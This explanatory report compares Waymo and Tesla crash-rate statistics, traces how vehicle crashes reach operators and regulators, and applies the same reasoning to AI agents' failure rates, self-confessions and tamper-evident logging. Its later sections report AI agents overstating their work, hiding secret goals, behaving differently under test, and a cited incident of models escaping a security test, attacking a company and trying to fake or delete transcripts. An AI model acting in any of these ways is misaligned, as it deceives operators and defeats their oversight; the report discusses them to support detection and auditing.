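The first concerns units. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. A fleet's rate is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes, 10.5 million crashed vehicles and 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The fictional fleet's rate of 2.0 should be compared with the 3.3, and is 39% lower. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make the fleet look slightly worse than average.

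The other mistake is to leave out the crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes to police. Robotaxi companies have to report minor crashes, so a raw comparison makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

To correct for this, an analyst divides the police figure by the share of crashes that reach the police. For injury crashes that share is 0.68, so the correction raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles includes this correction. Without it the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the benchmark, instead of 82%. The 0.68 is a national estimate and may be wrong for San Francisco or Phoenix, as Waymo acknowledges, but Waymo's interval doesn't include that uncertainty. Waymo makes no such correction for air bag deployments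 or serious injuries.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo and Tesla publish the best-known rates, but they calculate them very differently. Waymo's cars drive themselves, whereas Tesla's reports cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Crashes filed with NHTSA, grouped by injury and air bag deployment | Collisions that Tesla's cars transmit to the company |
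| Exposure | Miles with no human driver, by city | Miles with the system on, by type of road |
| Comparison | Human drivers in the same areas | Manually driven Teslas, and a "U.S. average" |
| Outsiders can recompute | Crash counts, rates, intervals and percentages | The overall U.S. average, and the road mix |
| Outsiders must trust the company for | Miles, and the facts in each crash report | Collisions, miles, and the split of the U.S. average by road type |

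Waymo counts the crashes it has reported to NHTSA in which no human was driving and something touched the Waymo car. It excludes cars standing in parking spaces, because police data don't count parked vehicles either. The human benchmark uses police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Compared with this benchmark, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes with an air bag deployment and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

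The 95% figure calls for more caution than the other two. It implies about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The December release also implied three, so Waymo apparently added none in another 100 million miles. That may well reflect safer driving, but some crashes may also not have been counted yet, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until a police report confirms a serious injury. Three more confirmed crashes would double the rate, though it would still be about 90% below the benchmark.

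Anyone can redo most of the calculation, because Waymo publishes its miles by city, the NHTSA report number of each crash, and the small map areas it uses for weighting. Its release notes, Waymo (2025), record changes of method and link to earlier versions of the data. However, no regulator publishes an independent mileage figure, so redoing the calculation would not reveal a false mileage. Outside studies have the same problem. For example, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's announced milestones as its measure of exposure.

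The most useful check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal crash narratives from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Allowing for chance, Waymo's rate could be anywhere between 1.0 and 1.6, still far below the human rate.

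The gap between 68% and Waymo's 82% arises largely because the two figures cover crashes of different severity. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Across all police-reportable crashes, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The study compares robotaxi crashes that people would normally report with human crashes that people did report, which probably understates Waymo's advantage.

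The study could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. This comparison covers every company that files reports, but it does not show how often each company's cars crash.

One of the main objections to Waymo's figures also confuses a share with a rate, which weakens it. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told the US Senate that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with 30% for human drivers. But the share can be higher even if rear-end crashes are less frequent. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them rear-end, and robotaxis driving the same distance have 22, 18 of them rear-end. Rear-end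 impacts then make up over 80% of the robotaxis' crashes, even though the robotaxis have fewer of them. IIHS found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven ones.

The group also points out that 45% of Waymo's reported crashes involve a car with no passengers, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Waymo concedes that this accounts for part of the benefit, but says that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that air bags deploy in empty Waymo cars too. The similar reduction in air bag deployments suggests that empty seats explain little of the result.

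The uncertainty in Waymo's crash rate depends on how many crashes it has had. About 183 are enough to estimate the injury rate to within roughly 15%, so the complaint that Waymo's mileage is a "drop in the bucket" beside the trillions of miles Americans drive each year is wrong for injuries. It is right for deaths.

The group's research director also cites Waymo cars that passed school buses or drove on rail tracks. A crash rate, however low, leaves out most such failures.

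Robotaxis could be held to the standard of all human drivers or only of those who drive for hire. Waymo compares itself with everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers, and says that no public data exist for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across the same range of crashes. Impact NYC has claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) says this is wrong. Waymo's published data include about three such crashes, so any comparison at that level of severity will be fragile.

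In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues matched human driving to Waymo's by hour as well as place, over 127 million Waymo miles. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average, and Waymo drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as human drivers do. Matching by hour makes the benchmark more careful but also easier for Waymo to beat, because humans driving at those places and times would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average driver. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than this benchmark. Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* quotes 81% from Waymo for the same 127 million miles, so the more careful benchmark hardly changed the result. Gizmodo's complaint that much of the evidence comes from the company still applies, since Waymo's researchers did this study using Waymo's miles.

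### Tesla's driver-assistance reports

Tesla measures miles per collision. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.3 million miles (0.19 per million miles). Miles per collision sounds more impressive than collisions per million miles but is harder to compare. An increase of 250,000 miles per collision prevents two collisions per million miles when the starting point is 250,000, but only a third of one when it is 750,000.

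With 830 collisions, chance contributes an error of about 7%. The serious doubts concern what Tesla compares this rate with.

Tesla calculates its "U.S. average" by dividing the miles that all vehicles drive by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. A car can need a tow without setting off an air bag, so this count probably includes milder crashes than Tesla's count of "major collisions" does. The federal data also have no matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla assumes that the average American's risk divides between them as it does for manually driven Teslas. It estimates the minor collisions in the U.S. average in the same way. Outsiders can therefore recompute the overall average without Tesla's internal data, but not the separate ones.

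In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calls Tesla's November 2025 report "marketing puffery". One of his objections is that the average car in the U.S. comparison is more than 12 years old. A new Tesla has automatic emergency braking and better crash protection whether FSD or a person is driving. Tesla admits that its U.S. average has limitations but says they don't alter the conclusion. It says the most direct comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and Teslas that people drive themselves.

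That comparison is better, and it gives FSD a much smaller advantage. Motorhead quotes Tesla's claim of nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. FSD's major-collision rate is 40% to 69% lower, depending on road type, or roughly two to three times fewer collisions. The smallest reduction is on local access roads, where FSD does only 4% of its driving. Separating the road types also removes most of the distortion from FSD's heavy highway use.

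Tesla's comparison doesn't remove the effect of drivers' choices about when to use FSD. Drivers may well avoid using it in heavy rain or at awkward junctions. Tesla is considerably more careful in its dossier than in its advertising. It states in the dossier that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are associations, not estimates of what FSD causes.

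A driver also takes over when FSD is about to make a mistake. Tesla lists the driver's ability to take control among the reasons for the low collision rate. The rate therefore measures the driver and FSD together. It is very weak evidence of how often FSD would crash alone, and it is not comparable to Waymo's rate.

To address the missing controls, Tesla adds tests on fixed routes in European cities. It also reports that its engineering fleet has driven more than 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision "due to" FSD's performance. By the rule for zero failures, those miles show only that the rate is below 3.8 per million. That limit is twenty times the rate of major collisions that Tesla reports in North America, so the miles are too few to confirm a rate close to that low.

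Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published studies of Tesla's Autopilot, told The Verge that he puts "very little faith" in Tesla's numbers because of what he calls the company's past deceptions. To answer that objection, Tesla would have to release its data on individual collisions and miles or let an outsider inspect it, because explaining the method further wouldn't be enough. The federal crash reports offer only a partial check because they don't include miles driven. Motorhead counts 950 air bag crashes in them involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026.

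Motorhead counts 24 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September 2026, or about 12 per million miles. This rate isn't directly comparable to the human rate of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, because the federal reports include many bumps that nobody would report to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, as in the IIHS study, the comparable rate would be about 2.6. The true share is probably higher, because the rules no longer require reports of the lightest crashes. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether Tesla's robotaxis crash more often than human drivers do.

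### Failure rates for AI agents

A shop can find out how often its refund agent fails by testing it or watching it at work, but the two rates measure different things.

In a constructed test, the tester chooses the tasks, knows how many there are and can check every result. If the agent fails 10 of 500 tasks, its failure rate on tasks like those is 2%, with an interval of about 1.0% to 3.6%. The interval accounts for chance within the test but not for any difference between the test tasks and what real customers ask for.

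Suppose the agent fails 1% of simple refunds and 10% of disputed ones. In a test with nine simple refunds for every disputed one, it fails 1.9% of the time. If 40% of real requests are disputes, it will fail 4.6% of the time in use, without any change in the agent. This is the highway problem again, and the remedy is the same: publish the rate for each type of task, and weight the rates by the mix in actual use. A test designed to break the agent, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in an email, is even further from a rate in use, because the tester supplies attacks that customers may rarely encounter. (An agent may also behave differently when it is under test.)

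A failure rate measured in use reflects the right mix of tasks, but the count of failures is less certain. The shop has to check whether each refund reached the customer, and it may check only the cases that draw complaints. It then knows the total number of tasks but misses many of the failures. The shop can instead check a random sample of finished tasks against the payment ledger. If it checks 3,000 and finds no failures, the rate in use is below about 0.1%, provided the sample was random and failures don't come in clusters. Clusters are likely, since every copy of an agent runs the same model and may make the same mistake on the same day.

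A failure rate also depends on the unit of exposure. An agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right will fail about 5% of its tasks if each task takes 50 actions and any error spoils it. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the agent sound more reliable, and the second is the one a customer cares about.

The equivalent of Waymo's mileage file for AI agents would list the tasks attempted in a stated period, by type of task and by version of the model and harness. If a developer publishes only the number of users, messages or units of text processed, readers cannot calculate how often the agent fails at a task. A user may start one task a month or a hundred a day, and a failed task can generate more text than a successful one because the agent keeps retrying.

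## How failures are detected and reach the operator

An operator can count only the failures it knows about. For a crash to be counted, the car has to detect it, store a record and send data to the operator, and then a person or a program has to recognise from the data that a crash occurred. A crash can be missed at any of these steps, by accident or by design. The risk is greatest for driver-assistance systems, which run in privately owned cars.

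### What a car records

Nearly every new car has an event data recorder, usually inside the module that controls the air bags. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, until a jolt makes it save them. US rules don't require carmakers to install a recorder, but they set minimum standards for any they do install. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) cites an estimate that 99.5% of model year 2021 passenger vehicles have a recorder.

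The US standard requires a recording when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. The fleet's robotaxi lost almost no speed when it scraped the van, so a recorder that follows this standard only would probably have saved nothing. It would probably also miss the very light contacts that make up much of Waymo's crash count. The robotaxi's cameras may well have captured the scrape, but somebody has to search the footage for it. An operator can set its own, more sensitive trigger, but must then sort real contacts from potholes and kerbs.

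The US standard for event data recorders in cars also doesn't require them to record whether any automation was on. In December 2024, NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten, but added nothing about automation. It had planned to consider such data, but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires recorders in new cars to log the state of systems such as automatic lane steering, which in effect shows whether driver assistance was on.

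UN Regulation 157, which applies in Europe and Japan but not in the US, requires a "data storage system for automated driving" in cars that can keep their lane while the driver may look away from the road. It records the time whenever the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe fault. The log shows whether the driver or the system was driving at a given second, but it holds no video, so it can't show what the car should have detected.

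A log of who was driving is useful because drivers sometimes don't know. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sums up the agency's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and 43 of these crashes happened less than five seconds later. A recorder that saved only the state at impact would correctly show that the driver was steering but would omit the likely cause.

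### Silent failures

Some failures show up in the system's own data, such as when a laser sensor cuts out. In a silent failure, the system goes wrong but its data show nothing unusual. For example, if a car misreads a school-zone sign and records the limit as 35 mph instead of 20, its log will show it driving lawfully at 34 mph.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system relies on cameras alone, and Tesla developed software to detect when something like glare or dust has degraded their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. If a carmaker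 measured poor visibility by counting the software's warnings, cars that failed to detect it could appear to encounter it less often.

A Ford's driver-monitoring system made a similar mistake before a fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road for one second in total, in three short glances, and otherwise at the screen in the centre of the car. The software rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. NTSB investigators could identify the error because the system had stored where he was looking as well as the rating. If it had stored only the rating, the record would have shown an attentive driver.

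### The two Ford crashes

The Ford was a Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. It hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph without braking and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, also without braking, and killed both of their drivers.

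Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an owners' forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked it for details. Yet both cars had several recorders and could transmit data to Ford.

| Record | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Recorded the crash | Recorded the crash |
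| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds and one photo | Last 5 seconds and one photo |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Last 2 seconds, with low-resolution images |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Stopped five and a half minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| Driver-alert data sent to Ford | Stopped 6 seconds before the crash | Included an alert 26 seconds before the crash |
| Automatic emergency call | None, probably because the feature was off | Made, but without BlueCruise data |

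Investigators never found out why the BlueCruise module in the San Antonio crash didn't save its data. Ford suggested that the module lost power before it could, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power.

Ford would not have learned of the San Antonio crash even if the car had recorded it perfectly. Ford had designed its data programmes to evaluate BlueCruise, and they did not transmit air bag deployments. The data stopped six seconds before the crash, which would have looked much like a car parking or losing its signal.

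Investigators needed Ford's help to read the modules, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. NTSB concludes that without this help, neither it nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on. A police report is an independent record that a crash happened, but in this case only Ford could read the data needed to tell whether the crash counted as a driver-assistance failure.

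### How much Tesla's telemetry captures

Tesla's cars report crashes to the company, but mostly those violent enough to fire an air bag, a seat-belt tightener or the hood device that protects pedestrians. The cars also need a mobile signal and an intact antenna to send a report. NHTSA found in April 2024 that because of these gaps Tesla did not know of every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one, and that the true crash rate was uncertain. The agency had found crashes that happened while Autopilot was on but that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

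In the same document, NHTSA reports that air bags deployed in 18% of all police-reported crashes in the US in 2021, across all makes. This is not the share of crashes that Tesla captures, but if Teslas crash like other cars, their telemetry would pick up roughly one police-reported crash in five or six. Nobody outside Tesla has the data to measure the actual share, which could be higher because belt tighteners can fire without an air bag, or lower because some signals never arrive.

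The missing crashes aren't all trivial. The Standing General Order requires a report when a car hits a pedestrian, even if the impact is too slow to set off an airbag or other restraint. Lost signals could also bias the failure rate downwards, because a car with a smashed antenna may never upload its crash, while miles driven without coverage can be uploaded later.

Tesla typically bases its published crash rates on deployments of these devices, so its definition of a crash roughly matches what its telemetry can detect. This makes the rate more consistent, but it is not the rate of all crashes.

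When the operator does learn of a crash, the car's data can reveal things that no police officer could find out. Using largely Tesla's own video and logs, NHTSA worked out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact in 109 frontal crashes. In 59 of them it was at least five seconds, which was important evidence that Autopilot had let drivers stop paying attention.

### A duty that starts with notice

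Ford reported both crashes to NHTSA after learning of them, as the Standing General Order requires. But the duty to report starts when a carmaker has notice of a crash, so one that collects no crash data may not have to report. The order does not require carmakers to build any means of learning about crashes.

The number of reports depends heavily on how a company learns of incidents. NTSB counted the Level 2 reports filed from July 2021 to December 2025 and found that Tesla had filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each. Tesla named telemetry as its source for 83% of its reports. Ford named telemetry for two of its reports, and in one of those cases the driver had told Ford.

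These numbers don't show that Teslas crash seventy times as often as Fords when driver assistance is on. Tesla drivers may use driver assistance more, but other makers' systems are common too. In a study of large carmakers that did not include Tesla, 54% of model year 2023 cars had automatic lane centring. NTSB thinks that differences between the systems can't explain so large a gap in reports, and concludes that the federal database probably misses many crashes. A low count in that database is therefore very weak evidence that a system is safe.

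In May 2026, Consumer Reports proposed that any company technically able to receive data from its cars should have a duty to identify crashes and report them. This duty would have covered Ford, which was already collecting BlueCruise data for its own purposes. But it would also reward carmakers for not building the capability to receive data.

NTSB recommended a remedy that avoids that problem. NHTSA would require every new car capable of Level 2 driving to carry telemetry that notifies the carmaker of reportable crashes. The technology exists, and the EU has required automatic emergency calls in new models since 2018. The telemetry would still miss crashes outside mobile coverage, and the requirement wouldn't cover cars already on the road. Privacy is a harder problem, because BlueCruise owners can now opt out of sharing data with Ford and keep using the system. A signal sent only after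 a crash, showing whether the system was on, would address much of the privacy concern.

NHTSA doesn't have to follow the recommendation, and its record suggests it may not. In 2017, NTSB asked it to require companies to report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with automation on. The Standing General Order covers part of that request, but not the miles. In 2026, NTSB closed the 2017 recommendation as "unacceptable action" and replaced it.

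Robotaxi operators own their cars and can inspect them every night, so they have less excuse for not knowing about a failure. But their duty to report a failure also depends on having notice of it.

### Tesla's late reports

Good telemetry doesn't guarantee prompt reports. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an "audit query", a check on whether a company is obeying the law, into Tesla's crash reports. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports, many of which reached the agency several months or more after the crash. Most concerned crashes that Tesla had to report within one or five days of learning about them. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch, and others one after another. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

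Whether a late report breached the order depends on when Tesla received notice of the crash, because the deadline runs from then. The deadline had not started to run if the fault kept Tesla from receiving notice, but Tesla arguably missed it if the data had arrived and nobody had processed them. NHTSA therefore began its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, by asking when Tesla first received notice of each crash. The agency also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and for details of car components that may have failed to communicate.

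In the fifth question of its September letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that it knew of from customer claims but had not reported. NHTSA had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or FSD on, and that Tesla might not have reported them. The question was potentially the most revealing in the letter because the list would have tested whether Tesla's crash reports were complete. Customers' complaints don't depend on the car's telemetry, although Tesla keeps the files.

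On 10 October, NHTSA sent a second letter with the same reference number. NHTSA left out the demand for that list without explaining why, and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits when its own data, such as telemetry, don't corroborate the allegations. This question also matters, because if a company reports a customer's crash only when its telemetry confirms it, any crash the telemetry misses will go unreported. But an explanation of a procedure is much weaker evidence than a list of crashes, since Tesla could describe a sound procedure that its staff don't follow.

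In its October letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency knew of from a news article. It asked whether Tesla had finished searching the older data in which its systems had failed to identify crashes, and whether any other source might be incomplete. It also asked Tesla to explain the sources it had named for the late reports, which included "Data Privacy Request" and "Employee Verbal Notification". If these labels mean what they seem to, Tesla learned of some crashes more or less by chance.

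Tesla's answers were due by 21 November 2025. The audit query appears to still be open, and NHTSA does not seem to have published a finding on whether Tesla broke the order. In the separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, Tesla has since told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system on. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting. At least one of the late reports, number 13781-7181, is among the seven crash reports that NHTSA later cited in that investigation as evidence of a possible safety defect.

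### When an AI agent reports its own failures

An AI agent's harness can detect some failures without the model's help, such as a tool that returns an error or a task that runs out of time. It will not detect a refund that the agent sent to the wrong customer, because every step ran normally. Unlike the operator of a self-driving car, the shop using the agent could ask it whether it did the job properly, but the answer would come from the same model that made the mistake.

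In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after its main answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. During training, a grader rewarded the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the main answer. The model therefore got no extra reward for hiding a bad answer, provided that the grader could recognise an honest confession.

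The researchers then tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including invented facts, broken instructions and answers that exploit flaws in the scoring. When the model misbehaved, it often confessed, and training improved its honesty modestly. OpenAI's summary, *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025), gives an average "false negative" rate of 4.4%. This is the share of all cases in which the model broke its instructions and did not confess. The share of failures it did not confess depends on how often it failed. That share would be 44% if the model broke its instructions in 10% of cases, but 11% if it did so in 40%.

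In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan trained models to admit simple factual mistakes, then gave them tasks with a secret harmful goal and questioned them afterwards. The trained models admitted to the hidden goals too. Detection based on their answers scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0 for the original model, which lied. In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to call a reporting tool when they were deceiving the user, and fewer harmful actions went undetected.

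These results are encouraging for deliberate misbehaviour, where the model in some sense has the information it needs to confess. They help much less with honest mistakes, which can cause silent failures. For example, an agent that misread the customer's account number may report in good faith that the refund went through.

An agent can also overstate its work in its summary. If the shop's agent settles 60 of 100 disputed refunds and reports that it has "worked through the disputes", a manager who reads only the summary will think the work went better than it did. This would be a serious problem for any operator that counts failures using only its agents' own summaries.

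### Estimating a failure rate from self-reports

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds and gets 200 of them wrong, a failure rate of 2%. It confesses to 75% of its failures and falsely confesses to failure on 1% of the refunds it handled correctly. The shop receives 150 true confessions and 98 false ones, so it would estimate a failure rate of about 2.5% if it counted them all.

The shop can correct for this if it knows how reliable the confessions are. If c is the share of tasks with a confession, s the share of failures that the agent confesses to, and f the share of successes that it wrongly reports as failures, the true failure rate is (c − f) / (s − f). Here, that is (0.0248 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01) = 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

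But the shop can't learn s and f from the confessions alone, so it has to check a sample of refunds against the payment ledger, including refunds with no confession, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. If an update lowers s from 75% to 50% and the agent still gets 200 refunds wrong, the number of confessions falls from 248 to 198. The shop could then announce a 20% drop in reported failures even though the agent made just as many errors.

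Even so, an employee who starts with the confessions will find failures much faster, because in this example 60% of the refunds with a confession failed, compared with 2% of all refunds. A confession may also explain what went wrong, which the ledger cannot do. The shop still needs the random sample to estimate the failures that the agent did not confess to.

Outsiders have a further reason to be cautious about an agent's reports of its own failures, because the operator controls the agent's instructions and often chooses the model. The operator can word its questions to invite reassurance, switch to a model that reports fewer of its failures, or never ask at all, in which case it will have fewer failures to report.

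## Keeping recorded failures from being altered

After a robotaxi logs a scrape, someone may try to change, delete or reorder the log entries. Hash chains and related methods can expose this tampering, but they can't detect failures that were never logged.

No software can stop the owner of a disk from wiping it. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) notes that preventing deletion requires something a computer can write to but not erase, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cryptography can only make a log tamper-evident, so that someone who checks it can tell that an entry has changed or disappeared.

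How well a log can be protected depends on who is tampering with it, which may be an intruder or the AI agent whose actions it records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and the investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts. A dishonest operator is harder to guard against, because it controls the machine, the software and usually the keys from the first entry onwards.

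### Hash chains

Suppose the robotaxi that scraped the van wrote eight log entries that night, E1 to E8, and E6 records the contact. In the log's hash chain, h1 = H(E1), h2 = H(h1, E2), and so on up to h8. If an employee changes E6 from "contact, right side" to "pothole", the recomputed h6 no longer matches the recorded one.

But a computer can recompute h6, h7 and h8 almost instantly, so a hash chain alone reveals tampering only when the person who changed an entry couldn't also change the hashes that follow it.

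A hash depends on the exact bytes of an entry, so the recorder has to write every event in one fixed format. Otherwise, a harmless change in the order of the fields will look like tampering.

### Erasing the keys

Schneier and Kelsey add a secret key that changes with every entry:

1. Before the first entry, the recorder and a trusted outside party agree on a secret key, A1.
2. When the recorder writes E1, it uses A1 to compute a message authentication code, which works like a hash but requires the key. The code covers the chain's current hash, and the recorder stores it with the entry.
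3. The recorder hashes A1 to get A2, and erases A1. It uses A2 for E2, and so on.

After E8, the car holds only A9. An intruder who takes over at that point cannot run the hash backwards to recover A6, so they cannot compute a valid code for an altered E6. The outside party still has A1, so it can derive every later key and check every code. The intruder also cannot cut off the end of the log without detection, because a properly finished log ends with a closing entry, and writing one directly after E5 would require A6.

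Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. It helps when somebody hacks a car, or when an agent turns against its instructions halfway through a task. It does not stop a dishonest operator, whose own software handles A1 and can keep a copy. With A1, the operator can compute every later key and rewrite the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey also acknowledge that entries the machine writes after an intruder takes over should not be trusted. They add that if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer, it is simpler to send each entry there immediately. A robotaxi would then have to upload its full logs, which would use a lot of bandwidth and transmit private data.

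Another proposal is for machines to store one another's latest hashes, so that anyone rewriting one log has to rewrite the others. This adds little protection within a fleet, where one company controls every log, but it would help more if the machines belonged to different companies.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. Someone who holds only the latest hash has to work through every later entry to confirm an early one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, avoid this by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. With the letters a to h for the hashes of the eight entries, the tree looks like this:

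```
                  root
              /          \
          abcd            efgh
         /    \          /    \
       ab      cd      ef      gh
      /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d  e    f  g    h
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives exact rules for a nearly identical tree. The hash of an entry is H(0, entry), and the hash of a pair is H(1, left, right). The 0 and the 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

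Suppose the insurer that paid for the van's door holds the root and wants to know whether the scrape is in the log. The operator sends it E6 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes e, gh and abcd. The insurer then computes:

1. f = H(0, E6)
2. ef = H(1, e, f)
3. efgh = H(1, ef, gh)
4. root = H(1, abcd, efgh)

If the result matches the root the insurer already holds, E6 is in the log exactly as the operator sent it. The insurer has not seen any other entry.

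The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each doubling of the log adds one level. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of 2^20 entries, about a million, needs 20, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3 KB proof, where a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the insurer received the root H(1, abcd, ef) when the log had six entries. The operator now sends abcd, ef and gh. The insurer combines the first two hashes to get the old root, and all three to get the new one. If the operator had altered E6 in the meantime, ef would be different, and the operator could not find hashes that produce both roots without breaking the hash function. For a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

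Neither proof shows how many crashes the log contains. The insurer can check the record of the scrape because it already knows the scrape happened, but an auditor who wants to count the crashes still has to go through the whole log.

Certificate Transparency uses these trees to monitor the companies that issue certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. According to *Certificate Transparency*, an article in Communications of the ACM, attackers used a false certificate from the Dutch issuer DigiNotar against people in Iran in August 2011. DigiNotar had by then known for more than a month that somebody had broken into its systems. At least 531 certificates turned out to be fraudulent. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers enter certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for ones they never requested.

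The scheme is meant to lead browsers to reject any certificate that is not in a log. This gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate, whereas an operator has no such reason to log a crash.

### When the operator holds both the log and the keys

An operator with sole control of the log and its keys can defeat all three designs. It can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the hashes, codes and signatures. It can also delete the latest entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens AI-written plans for editing genomes. The paper acknowledges that the software's chained log exposes accidental changes and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

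The remedy is to give somebody else a checkpoint. For a Merkle tree, the checkpoint is the root, the number of entries and the time, all signed by the operator. If the operator rewrites an old entry, it can no longer produce a consistency proof from the checkpoint. If it deletes entries from the end, the log will have fewer entries than the number in the checkpoint. The signature also prevents the operator from plausibly claiming that the holder made up the checkpoint.

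A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. The scrape happened at ten to midnight, so if the operator sends a checkpoint every hour, on the hour, it has ten minutes to alter the entry without detection. If it sends one only when it closes its crash list on 31 October, it has a month. The schedule therefore matters as much as the cryptography, and the holder has to notice when a checkpoint is late.

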